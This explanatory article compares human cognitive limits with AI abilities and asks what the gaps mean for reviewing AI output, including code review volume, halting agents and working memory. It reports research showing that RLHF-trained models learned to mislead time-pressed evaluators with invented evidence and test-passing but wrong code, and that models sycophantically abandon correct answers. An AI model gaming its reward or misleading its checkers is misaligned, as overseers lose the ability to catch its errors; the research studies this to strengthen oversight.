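# Human cognitive limits, how AI models compare, and what the gaps mean for checking AI work

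## What it takes to check an AI's work, and how human and model abilities are compared

Human oversight of AI means monitoring, judging and correcting what an AI system does, either during training or once people use it. A checker is the person who judges a particular output, action or plan. Checkers read at a limited pace, keep only a few things in mind at a time, follow a limited number of steps and lose attention when they monitor something for a long time. A cognitive bottleneck is a mental limit on how much, how fast or how reliably a person can do a task. AI models have different limits, and this mismatch affects how well people can check what models produce.

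### The parts of a check

Suppose a programmer at an online shop must accept or reject a change to the shop's code. An agent (an AI model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor) wrote the change overnight. It covers fourteen files and changes how the shop calculates refunds. In the second file, the agent changed a function to return an amount in cents instead of euros. It then adjusted all the code that uses this amount except a monthly tax report in the twelfth file, which will now show refunds a hundred times too large. The automatic tests all pass because none of them runs the tax report.

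To catch this, the programmer has to read both passages, and people read code slowly. She must still remember that the amount is in cents when she reaches the twelfth file, and she must follow it from one function to the next until it reaches the report. By then she may have spent an hour reading, mostly lines with nothing wrong in them, and she has to be as alert as when she started. She also needs to know the subject, because a newcomer may not know that the tax report takes amounts in euros. Then she has to decide to hold up a change that passes every test, perhaps on only a suspicion.

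These demands run into different kinds of limits. Reading speed limits how much the programmer can check in a given time, so she gets further with more time. Working memory, which lets a person hold and manipulate a small amount of information for a few seconds, has a limited capacity that extra time does not enlarge. Much the same is true of the number of reasoning steps she can follow unaided. Alertness and judgement are not fully reliable, so she misses this mistake even though she has spotted others like it many times. Knowledge is limited in breadth, since nobody knows every subject that an agent's work may draw on. The remedy depends on the kind of limit. Splitting the fourteen files among four reviewers gets them read faster, but it makes this mistake harder to find because the second and twelfth files may go to different people.

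The agent processes the same code with a language model, which reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Each run of the model's network, called a forward pass, produces one token, which is added to the text before the next run. The context window, measured in tokens, is the text that the model can take into account at one time. Before and between its actions, the model usually writes out some reasoning, called its chain of thought, which carries intermediate results from one forward pass to later ones.

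An agent can have both files in its context window and still get the tax report wrong. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a similar problem in a game where players open boxes one by one to find hidden objects and should avoid boxes already ruled out. Eleven people averaged 0.900 out of 1 from memory and 0.981 with a record of their past moves. The ten models always had the record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder version with images. GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when the image came with text that added no new information. Although the human sample was small, there was a large contrast between the people, who had trouble remembering their moves, and the models, which had trouble using information they already had.

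### When checking is easier than producing

Much of the case for human oversight rests on the idea that checking work takes less effort than producing it, which is often true. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) includes a planning problem that illustrates this. A traveller has fourteen days to spend four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik, with each flight day counting for both cities. Direct flights connect London with each of the other two cities, and the traveller wants to meet a friend who will be in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. Finding a plan requires trying different orders of the cities. One that works is Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, London on days 7 to 10 and Bucharest on days 10 to 14, and checking it only requires counting the days and looking up two flights and the friend's dates. The advantage grows with the number of cities. Ten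 cities can be visited in 3,628,800 different orders, but checking a finished plan involves only ten stays and nine flights.

The check is short because the traveller has written down all the conditions and can test each one separately. In the refund change, the agent switched the amount from euros to cents in a moment, but to be sure that the switch does no harm, the programmer must look at every piece of code that uses the amount, including code the agent never edited. Nothing marks the spot where an edit is missing. An error that passes the visible tests and gives no other sign of itself is called a silent defect. Ruling out such defects can take more work than writing the change from scratch, since a programmer who wrote it herself would have come across many of the uses along the way. All this work is needed only to accept the change, because one fault is enough to reject it.

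### Comparing models with people, ability by ability

What people find hard is a poor guide to which parts of an AI's work need the closest checking. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) points out that people struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but easily draw a box around each cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but matched people at picking out objects only in the 2010s. Erdil thinks the two kinds of difficulty are related. He argues that natural selection has had a very long time to improve perception and movement, so nearly everyone does them well and they feel easy, whereas formal reasoning is recent. Checkers therefore need to compare human and model abilities one at a time, and two groups of researchers have proposed ways to do this.

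Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score ten abilities, worth ten points each, drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of test results. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got the full ten points for mathematics and for reading and writing, nine for general knowledge, seven for reasoning on new problems and six for hearing. It got four each for working memory, vision and retrieval from long-term memory, three for speed, and none for storing new long-term memories.

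The individual scores matter more than the total for checking AI work. GPT-5 had full marks for working memory in text and lost six points on sound, images and combinations of the two. It also had full marks for the speed of reading, writing and simple arithmetic, and lost the other seven points for speed on tasks such as reacting to a signal or moving a pointer. Neither low score matters much when the job is to read code. The scale also stops at the level of a proficient adult. A model that reads a thousand times faster than its checker gets the same single point for reading speed as one that only matches the checker, so the framework can show where models fall short of people but not how far they exceed them.

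*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also questions the single total, since a plain average lets strength in one ability make up for failure in another. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, GPT-5's score of zero for storing memories would reduce its total from 57% to zero. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves call equal weights one option among many and recommend reporting the whole profile, because a system with 90% overall and no long-term storage would still have a kind of amnesia.

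*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out Google DeepMind's alternative. Its taxonomy has eight basic faculties (perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions) and two that combine them, problem solving and social cognition. Metacognition is a system's knowledge of its own thinking and its ability to monitor and control that thinking. Executive functions include planning and holding back a wrong response. Under the paper's protocol, evaluators first give the system many tasks for each faculty, preferably private ones so that no model has trained on the answers. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they calculate the share of these people the system outperforms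 in each faculty.

A percentile is more informative than a pass mark because it separates a system that beats half of the sample from one that beats 99% of it. But it also has a ceiling, since it can't separate systems that beat everyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten faculties because, they say, it depends partly on hardware and networks, and they recommend measuring it alongside them. They also leave out creativity, tests of whole workflows in real use, and a system's propensities (what it tends to do, as opposed to what it can do). Leaving out propensities is a serious omission for oversight, because a checker worries as much about whether an agent cuts corners as about whether it can do the work.

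The two frameworks cover the parts of the refund check unevenly:

| Part of the check | Kind of human limit | Ability in the 2025 framework, with GPT-5's points | Faculty in Google DeepMind's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the change | Rate | Reading and writing, 10 of 10; reading speed, 1 of 1 | Perception, which includes understanding code |
| Holding it in mind | Capacity | Working memory, 4 of 10; for text alone, 2 of 2 | Attention, memory |
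| Following its logic | Capacity | On-the-spot reasoning, 7 of 10 | Reasoning |
| Staying alert | Reliability | No separate ability | Attention |
| Knowing the subject | Breadth | General knowledge, 9 of 10; long-term storage, 0 of 10; retrieval, 4 of 10 | Memory, learning |
| Deciding | Reliability | No separate ability | Metacognition, executive functions |

Google DeepMind's list covers all six parts, but the profiles Burnell and colleagues published are of hypothetical systems. Good tests are scarce for attention and metacognition, the abilities a checker would most like to have tested. Burnell and Kelly (2026), announcing the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, named both among the five faculties with the largest gap in evaluation, along with learning, executive functions and social cognition. They offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests.

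GPT-5's profile is now out of date, but in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. For newer models, there are results on single faculties. One test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of unfamiliar games that the player must work out without instructions. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter that kept its reasoning from one request to the next, and it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The 37-point difference between the two setups supports the advice of Burnell and colleagues to test the whole system, including its tools, rather than the model alone. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra kept its notes in a compact algebraic notation that it devised itself. A person who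 wants to follow its play has to decipher those notes first.

Wider comparisons published in 2026 mostly tested models from 2025. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 people 153 questions and compared them with 18 models on tasks such as inferring what others believe, planning, and judging one's own knowledge. The best model scored 66.8 and the engineers, the strongest of the three human groups, scored 66.7, which is effectively a tie. The median model scored 57.9, below the engineers, doctoral students and high-school students, and most models fell well short of people in metacognition and self-awareness.

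### When a gap matters

Many differences between people and models do not impair checking. For any given gap, it helps to ask whether the check needs the limited ability, whether the checker notices when that ability fails, and whether an aid can replace it without relying on the model being checked.

The programmer does not have to compute refunds in her head, because the tests do the arithmetic, so it does not matter to her review that a model is better at mathematics. Whether she catches the mistake depends on whether she remembers the second file, since the mistake lies in the relation between the two files and neither looks wrong alone. What a check requires also depends on how people arrange the work. If the shop had a rule against changing the unit of an existing function, so that a function returning cents needed a new name, the old code would keep working in euros and she would not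 have to remember the second file.

A programmer who runs out of time knows which files she has not read, and she can refuse to approve them. If she has forgotten about the cents, the twelfth file looks fine to her and the review feels complete. Limits of capacity and reliability are therefore harder to notice, and more dangerous, than limits of rate. People do have some sense of their own errors. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 open-weight models with published human data on two-choice questions, where each answer came with a confidence rating. Anyone can download these models, and they were well short of the strongest. On a scale where 0.5 means that confidence was uninformative and 1 means that every right answer got more confidence than every wrong one, people scored 0.714 and the models averaged 0.573. So people miss a good many of their own errors, and asking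 one of these models how sure it is would have helped little. The probabilities that the models computed for their answers separated right from wrong about as well as people's ratings did, which suggests that the models' stated confidence failed to convey some of the available information.

If the shop's code attaches a unit to every amount, the compiler (the program that translates code into a form the machine can run) can reject any line that mixes cents with euros. This check works however tired the programmer is and whichever model wrote the line. The agent's own summary of its change is much less help, because an agent that overlooked the tax report will probably leave it out of the summary too.

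How much a checker can rely on help from a second model depends on what that model provides. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to AGI Society, OpenAI reported that an internal model had produced the proposed proof and that GPT-6 Astra had then formalised and verified it, but independent scrutiny was still to come. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language that lets a small program check every step without relying on either model's judgement. People still have to check that the formal statement of the theorem matches the problem mathematicians posed.

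## Reading speed and the time available for review

Reading speed is the easiest of a checker's limits to measure. It restricts checking more when models write more or when checkers have less time set aside to read.

### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second, whether a person is typing, talking or memorising playing cards. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. To find the rate for a task, Zheng and Meister work out how many different things the person could have done in the time, ignoring differences that don't affect the result, such as how hard a typist hits a key. They then divide the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify what the person actually did by the number of seconds it took.

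An expert typist copies 120 words a minute, or ten keystrokes a second at five characters a word. Each character of ordinary English carries only about one bit because the text is so predictable. For example, anyone who has read "the programmer checked the refu" can guess the next two letters. The typist's rate is therefore about 10 bits per second. It would be 50 bits per second if the typist were equally likely to press any of 32 keys, since each keystroke would then carry five bits. Typists rely on the predictability of English, and they slow down sharply when they have to copy random characters.

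Zheng and Meister's other examples range from about 5 to 18 bits per second:

| Task | Calculation | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing from a manuscript | 10 characters a second at 1 bit each | 10 |
| Speaking at the pace recommended for teaching | 160 words a minute, 5 characters a word, 1 bit each | 13 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 12 |
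| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 5 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 18 |

The last three rows come from record holders, so most people would be slower.

Many people find the figure hard to believe because they seem to see a whole scene in detail at a glance. Zheng and Meister answer that sharp, colourful vision covers only a few degrees around the point of gaze, and that people can recount little of a scene once they close their eyes. They also argue that anyone with a photographic memory would win the memory contests, whose champions manage only about 10 bits per second. Their answer on unconscious processing is weaker. Experimenters can only find out what someone has absorbed from that person's behaviour, which has the same speed limit, so Zheng and Meister concede that nobody can refute the idea of faster unconscious processing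 in its most general form.

Part of the disagreement is about what the figure counts. Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that it includes the choices that change the outcome of a task but not the work of carrying them out, such as the finger movements behind each keystroke. Jiang also thinks people may have a faster inner stream of plans or meanings, and treats its size as an open question.

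Estimates for language alone are higher. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites about 39 bits per second for speech across 17 languages and 28 to 45 for reading. Much of the gap probably comes from different assumptions about how well people predict the next word, since fewer correct guesses mean more bits per word. Xie and Alanwar consider such estimates accurate to about a factor of ten. For checking AI work, the difference between 10 and 40 bits per second matters little, and counting words is more practical.

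### Reading speed against writing speed

In a meta-analysis of reading studies, Brysbaert estimated that people silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, the figure that Xie and Alanwar use. That is about four words, or 5.3 tokens, a second. A person reading at this speed can't keep up with a model that writes faster.

A million tokens is about 750,000 words. At 238 words a minute, a person needs about 52 hours to read them, or six and a half eight-hour working days without a break. A model that writes 100 tokens a second would produce the same text in 2 hours and 47 minutes, so 19 people would have to read non-stop to keep up with it. Twenty copies of the model running at once would need about 380 readers.

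These figures are for prose that a person reads once. Code takes longer when the reader has to trace a value from one file to another, as the programmer in the refund example did. But much of what an agent writes is abandoned drafts and tool logs, and nobody needs to read all of that if something reliable can pick out the parts that matter.

The amount of code people might have to read has grown rapidly. GitHub, a code-hosting site, received about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. At Anthropic, Claude writes more than 80% of the code that engineers merge, and they ship roughly eight times as much code per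 quarter as they did before 2025, Fortune (2026) reports. Human code review is now the bottleneck there, according to The Next Web. Some researchers have largely stopped reading code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more.

### The coverage ratio

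*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) expresses the shortage of review time as an inequality. Let V be the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L the time a reviewer needs to check one properly, and C the reviewer time available. The reviewers can check everything properly only if V × L ≤ C. If C is smaller, the coverage ratio C/(VL) is the share of the necessary review time that they have.

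Suppose a team's agents produce 200 outputs a day, each takes 15 minutes to review, and the team has six hours for reviewing. Reviewing everything would take 3,000 minutes and the team has 360, so the coverage ratio is 360/3,000 = 0.12. The team can check 24 outputs properly and leave 176 unread, or spend 1 minute and 48 seconds on each.

Checking only a small share of outputs can also make the agents look more reliable than they are. Suppose 5% of outputs contain an error, so that 200 outputs contain ten errors on average, and a full 15-minute review catches 80% of errors. A team with time to check everything would find eight errors and miss two, while a team that checks 24 outputs at random would find about one and miss nine. A manager who sees only the errors that reviewers report would conclude that the second team's agents were more reliable. Naito argues more generally that institutions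 respond to the errors they detect, while undetected errors grow with the volume of outputs.

The review time L is harder to estimate than V or C. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, point out that it can't be inferred from an output's length, because a short answer may contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may be quick to check. They use the term "verification debt" for the checking that remains to be done after people have started to rely on a result. Their example is OpenAI's release of more than 700 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts covering 372 families of problems, a month after its Navier–Stokes result. The manuscripts were at different stages of verification, and OpenAI later revised or withdrew some of them. A formalised proof takes people far less time to review than an informal one.

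Hiring more reviewers delays a shortage of review time by less than one might expect. Naito shows that a review load growing by a fixed percentage each year always eventually overtakes a staff growing by a fixed number of people. If the load grows by 30% a year and the staff otherwise stays the same size, doubling the staff postpones the shortage by ln 2 / ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years. Halving the growth rate roughly doubles the time left. Anthropic's eightfold rise in code is three doublings, and twice as many reviewers would have kept pace with only the first.

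Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis and intends it for high-stakes fields where anyone can submit work and no mechanical check can settle whether it is correct. Patent examination is one such field. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. A patent office can't easily turn applicants away, whereas a company that runs its own agents can lower V directly by starting fewer of them, although it then gets less output.

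Patent examination also offers evidence of what happens when reviewers have less time for each item. Naito cites research on examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. After promotion, they searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. The lost time is the more likely explanation, since promoted examiners have more experience, which should improve their work, though promotion may also change other parts of the job. A shortage of time favours approval because examiners need time to find and write down grounds for rejecting an application. The same holds for a programmer who has to explain what is wrong with an agent's change before sending it back.

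### How people review code that AI writes

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, a proposal that others can read and comment on before someone merges it into the shared code. Pull requests leave detailed records, so researchers can see what reviewers do when the number of requests grows faster than the time available to review them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer. The engineers had nearly reached it by April 2026, when about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. By then the total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the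 number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level. If each pull request needed as much review time as before and each reviewer had the same hours, the coverage ratio fell by half.

The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviews with a written comment fell from 39% of pull requests to 21%, and silent approvals stayed at about 50%. Almost all of the decline in human review was therefore in reviews with written comments. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they silently approved roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention and approved other pull requests with little scrutiny.

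The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right, but they note that such measures miss many defects. Neither count would have included the faulty tax report in the refund example until someone opened it and noticed the wrong amounts. The company was also a favourable case, with many new projects and no limit on AI tool spending.

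AI-written code does not seem to be quicker to review. At one company, AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than others of similar size and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging, though the number of review rounds was about the same. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a larger analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds than human-written code.

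In open-source AI projects, people still review most changes but comment less per line of code. Bodkin and colleagues compared pull requests from 224 organisations in early 2024 with those from late 2025 to mid-2026. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code by the end. People other than the author still reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically eight percentage points lower, but this gap vanished when each contributor was weighted equally. Comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the early-2024 rate for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the others. This decline suggests that reviewers paid less attention but doesn't establish it, because they may have had less to object to, or AI may write longer code for the same job. Review was least common for 42 accounts that used automation to submit pull requests in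 bulk and had at least 300 merged in a quarter. People reviewed fewer than 30% of their pull requests, down from about half in early 2024.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests written by agents. But when it compared agents with human authors in the same projects, people had visibly taken part in reviewing about 30% of the pull requests from each group. The 61% therefore reflects which projects the agents worked on, as well as approvals that left no comment. People did comment differently on the agents' work. About 26% of human comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failed test, compared with 1.6% of those on pull requests by people.

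*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used the same public dataset and found that 28.3% of agent-written pull requests were merged within a minute. The median pull request in this group changed 68 lines, which is a lot to check in that time. But the share was 43% for OpenAI's Codex and 0.1% for GitHub Copilot, a difference too large to be explained by how careful the reviewers were. Some developers probably read the agent's work in their coding tool first, then open the pull request and merge it straight away.

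Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that more than half of the merged agent-written pull requests in their sample had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, the share had fallen close to the 14% usual for human-written ones. This is the best evidence that review can recover as people get used to agents, but it depends on who counts as a reviewer. In 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. If that developer counts as the author, agent-written code gets less independent review than human-written code. If not, it gets more.

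There is evidence that people give each code change less attention as the volume of changes grows, and the clearest case is the company that He and colleagues studied. The public data don't support the stronger claim that people generally merge AI-written code unread.

### Training models on people's approval

Poor reviewing can also make a model worse when developers train it on people's verdicts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings. They then train the first model to give answers that the second predicts people will rate highly. If raters overlook certain kinds of error, this training can reward the first model for making them.

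Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with ordinary training methods in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models of that period, with about seven billion parameters, to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Then they asked people to judge answers from before and after the training under a time limit. These people's judgments were not used in the training.

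The rewards came from other sources. For the questions, one reward was designed to match judgements by people with no time limit, and another to match votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' answers. For the programs, Wen and colleagues first observed that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests available for its problem. They used a much larger set of tests to decide whether the program was correct.

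Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering then had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes for each program and could run it on tests of their own. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew which version of the model had produced the work. After training, the evaluators approved more of the outputs, although the models were barely more often right. The false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct, rose sharply in all three cases:

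| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | False positives before training | False positives after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements without a time limit | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes about 16 minutes to read, so a person can read about a fifth of one in three minutes. The evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument for its answer, and training had made those arguments more persuasive, with more believable invented evidence and fewer contradictions. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would be wrong half the time. Evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time about the model trained on judgements without a time limit, up from 42.9% before the training.

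The programs misled people in a different way, because the trained model wrote code with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators found this code hard to follow and relied on running tests instead. The trained model's wrong programs often passed all three to five of an evaluator's tests, whereas the untrained model's typically failed the first. The evaluators had not become careless, since they spent an average of 558 seconds on each of the trained model's programs and 540 on each of the untrained model's.

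Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. These models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem. The role of time pressure is less certain because no group of evaluators judged the same outputs without a time limit, so we don't know how many of the errors a slower reader would have caught. One of the flawed rewards came from people who were not in a hurry, so giving raters more time may reduce the problem without removing it.

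The programming result is more relevant to coding agents because it didn't depend on which arguments people preferred. Any training that rewards code for passing a limited set of tests can favour programs that pass those tests but fail elsewhere. A reviewer who only has time to check whether the tests pass will then approve those programs without noticing the defects.

A reviewer who has no time to read an answer may ask the model whether it is sure, but later work suggests that this common quick check is also unreliable. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models trained to satisfy people may learn to treat the question as a sign that their first answer was wrong, and abandon it even when it was right. This is an interpretation of the models' behavior, since the study did not examine their inner workings. If it is correct, a reviewer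 who sees a model change its answer learns very little about which answer to trust.

### Stopping an agent in time

A checker may also have to stop an agent while it is still working. Noticing a problem can take much longer than pressing a stop button, because the checker may have to read everything the agent has written up to that point. Suppose an agent writes 100 tokens a second and does something harmful after ten minutes. By then it has written 60,000 tokens. A person who started reading when the agent started writing would reach the harmful step after about 3 hours and 9 minutes, and the agent may have finished long before then.

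*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. In that time, an agent writing 100 tokens per second produces another 3,500 tokens, which would take a person about 11 minutes to read. It could also delete a database or send confidential files to a stranger. The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice the problem and decide to act, which is much longer than 35 seconds if a person has to do it by reading.

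An automatic halt can shorten that part as well, if a monitoring program triggers it as soon as it detects a forbidden action. The program will miss some harmful actions and sometimes stop useful work needlessly. The possible damage also depends on what the agent can reach before it stops. OpenAI now runs its frontier training without live internet access, which limits the damage a model can do outside the company before a halt takes effect. For irreversible actions, it is safer to make the agent wait for a person's permission, provided that person still reads the requests before approving them.

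## Working memory: how much can be considered together

Working memory limits how many facts a person can keep in mind and connect. In the refund example, extra reading time would not help the programmer if she had forgotten the second file's switch to cents by the time she reached the twelfth file.

### From seven items to four chunks

The best-known figure for this limit, seven, comes from a 1956 article by the psychologist George Miller. Cowan (2015) recounts in *George Miller's magical number of immediate memory in retrospect* that Miller drew on three kinds of task. People who heard a tone and had to say which of several learned categories it belonged to could use only five to nine categories. People who repeated a list of random digits, letters or words in order managed about seven. People also seemed able to tell how many objects were in a group without counting, up to about seven.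 Miller suspected that the agreement was a coincidence. In 2000 he wrote to Cowan that he had known in the 1950s of a lower figure, about four, for recalling the latest items in a running list. He thought people reached seven by combining a beginning they had rehearsed with an ending that still echoed in their minds.

Rehearsal lets people recall more items than they can hold in attention. Someone who silently repeats five digits can hold three more in attention and recall eight. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2000) reviewed experiments that prevent rehearsal and grouping. In some, people kept repeating a single word while they took in the items. In others, they saw too many items at once to rehearse or group them. Under these conditions, people held three to five items on average, and individuals ranged from two to six.

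These figures are numbers of chunks, which are groups of concepts closely linked to one another and only loosely linked to whatever else the person has in mind. The twelve letters FBICBSIBMIRS are too many to hold one by one, but they make four chunks for a reader who recognises the FBI, CBS, IBM and the IRS. According to research that Cowan cites, expert chess players hold about as many chunks as other players, but their chunks are larger. An experienced programmer may likewise hold "convert to euros, add tax, round" as a single step.

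Chunks come from long-term memory, so they help most with familiar material. To form a new chunk quickly, a person has to hold all its parts in mind at once, which limits it to about four parts, although it can grow gradually afterwards. An expert reviewing an agent's unusual design probably has fewer existing chunks to draw on and loses some of this advantage.

Psychologists still disagree about what the limit of four items reflects. Some think working memory has a fixed number of slots, while others think it is a limited resource that people can spread more thinly over more items. The 2024 paper *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* describes both the definition and the measurement of the limit as disputed. Under either theory, a reviewer who tries to keep ten facts in mind will lose some of them or hold them too vaguely to use.

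### Relating facts to one another

People seem to lose track of how facts go together before they forget the facts themselves. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) gave people word lists of different lengths and tested them on a word chosen at random. They made more errors on longer lists, mostly by choosing another word from the same list, and rarely chose a word that had not been on it. A programmer could similarly remember that one amount is now in cents but misremember which one.

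In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and colleagues measured how many variables people can relate at once. For each problem, participants had to complete a partial description so that it matched bar charts of invented data on an everyday topic. The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience with this kind of data.

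One topic was people's preference for fresh cake over frozen cake. If this preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake, freshness and flavor interact. In a three-way interaction, that difference in preference depends on a third variable, such as whether the cake has icing. Each variable had two values, so three variables gave 8 combinations, four gave 16 and five gave 32.

Participants were slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and on five-way interactions they did no better than chance. The University of Queensland (2005) reported that they made comments such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back" at the four-way level. The amount of information on the page does not explain the drop, because Halford's team compared each harder problem with a pair of easier ones that together had the same number of bars and about as much text.

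The team chose problems that people could not easily break into smaller ones. Much everyday reasoning can be broken up this way, and a reviewer can follow a long calculation with many variables if each step involves only two or three of them. The limit of about four variables matters when the effect of each one depends on all the others.

### Why a context window is not a larger working memory

Some models can take in a million tokens at once, but the context window is more like the pages on a reader's desk than the four chunks the reader can hold in mind. Text in the window stays there word for word, while a person soon forgets a digit they don't rehearse. The model still has to find the relevant parts and combine them.

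Most language models do this with a mechanism called attention. As the network processes each token, it scores the relevance of every earlier token and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. It then draws most information from the tokens with the highest weights. Similar entries therefore compete for weight. Suppose the current value of a refund gets 20 times the weight of each outdated value, and nothing else gets any. With 3 outdated values, the current one receives 20/23 of the weight, or 87%. With 39 it receives 34%, and with 399 only 5%. This is only an illustration, because real models repeat this step many times in parallel and over many layers, and they can learn sharper distinctions. But it shows how a model can fail to use a value that is well inside its window.

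### The n-back test

Early attempts to measure a model's working memory used the n-back task from psychology. A person sees letters one at a time and says whether each matches the letter n places earlier. In the 2-back version, the last letter of the series K, T, K is a match. People's performance drops sharply at 3-back.

Gong, Wan and Wang (2024), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, tested GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, on 50 sequences of 24 letters at each level, with eight matches per sequence. They scored it with d′, which compares the share of matches the model reported with the share of non-matches it wrongly reported as matches. A d′ of 0 means the model could not tell matches from non-matches. A model that reports 69% of matches and wrongly reports 31% of non-matches has a d′ of about 1, which the researchers took as the sign of a capacity limit. GPT-3.5's d′ fell to about 1 at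 3-back, and they concluded that its working memory limit was strikingly similar to that of people.

Cowan had already excluded the n-back task from estimates of human capacity, because people have to keep updating the list while they make comparisons, and the updating takes up memory too. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, found another problem that arose with models. They made each model name the earlier letter that it was using for the comparison, so they could see which task it was carrying out. These are the shares of letters that three of the models named correctly:

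| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 51% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

When Qwen was given instructions for the 2-back task, it compared each letter with the one just before, which is the 1-back task. A person who did this would seem to have misunderstood the instructions. Models in the middle group, which included GPT-3.5, tended to start with the right task and drift towards an easier one. To test why, Hu and Lewis inserted 1-back answers into the record of earlier replies for another model in this group. The more they inserted, the more often the model went on giving 1-back answers. So the drift came at least partly from copying earlier mistakes, which is a different fault from running out of memory.

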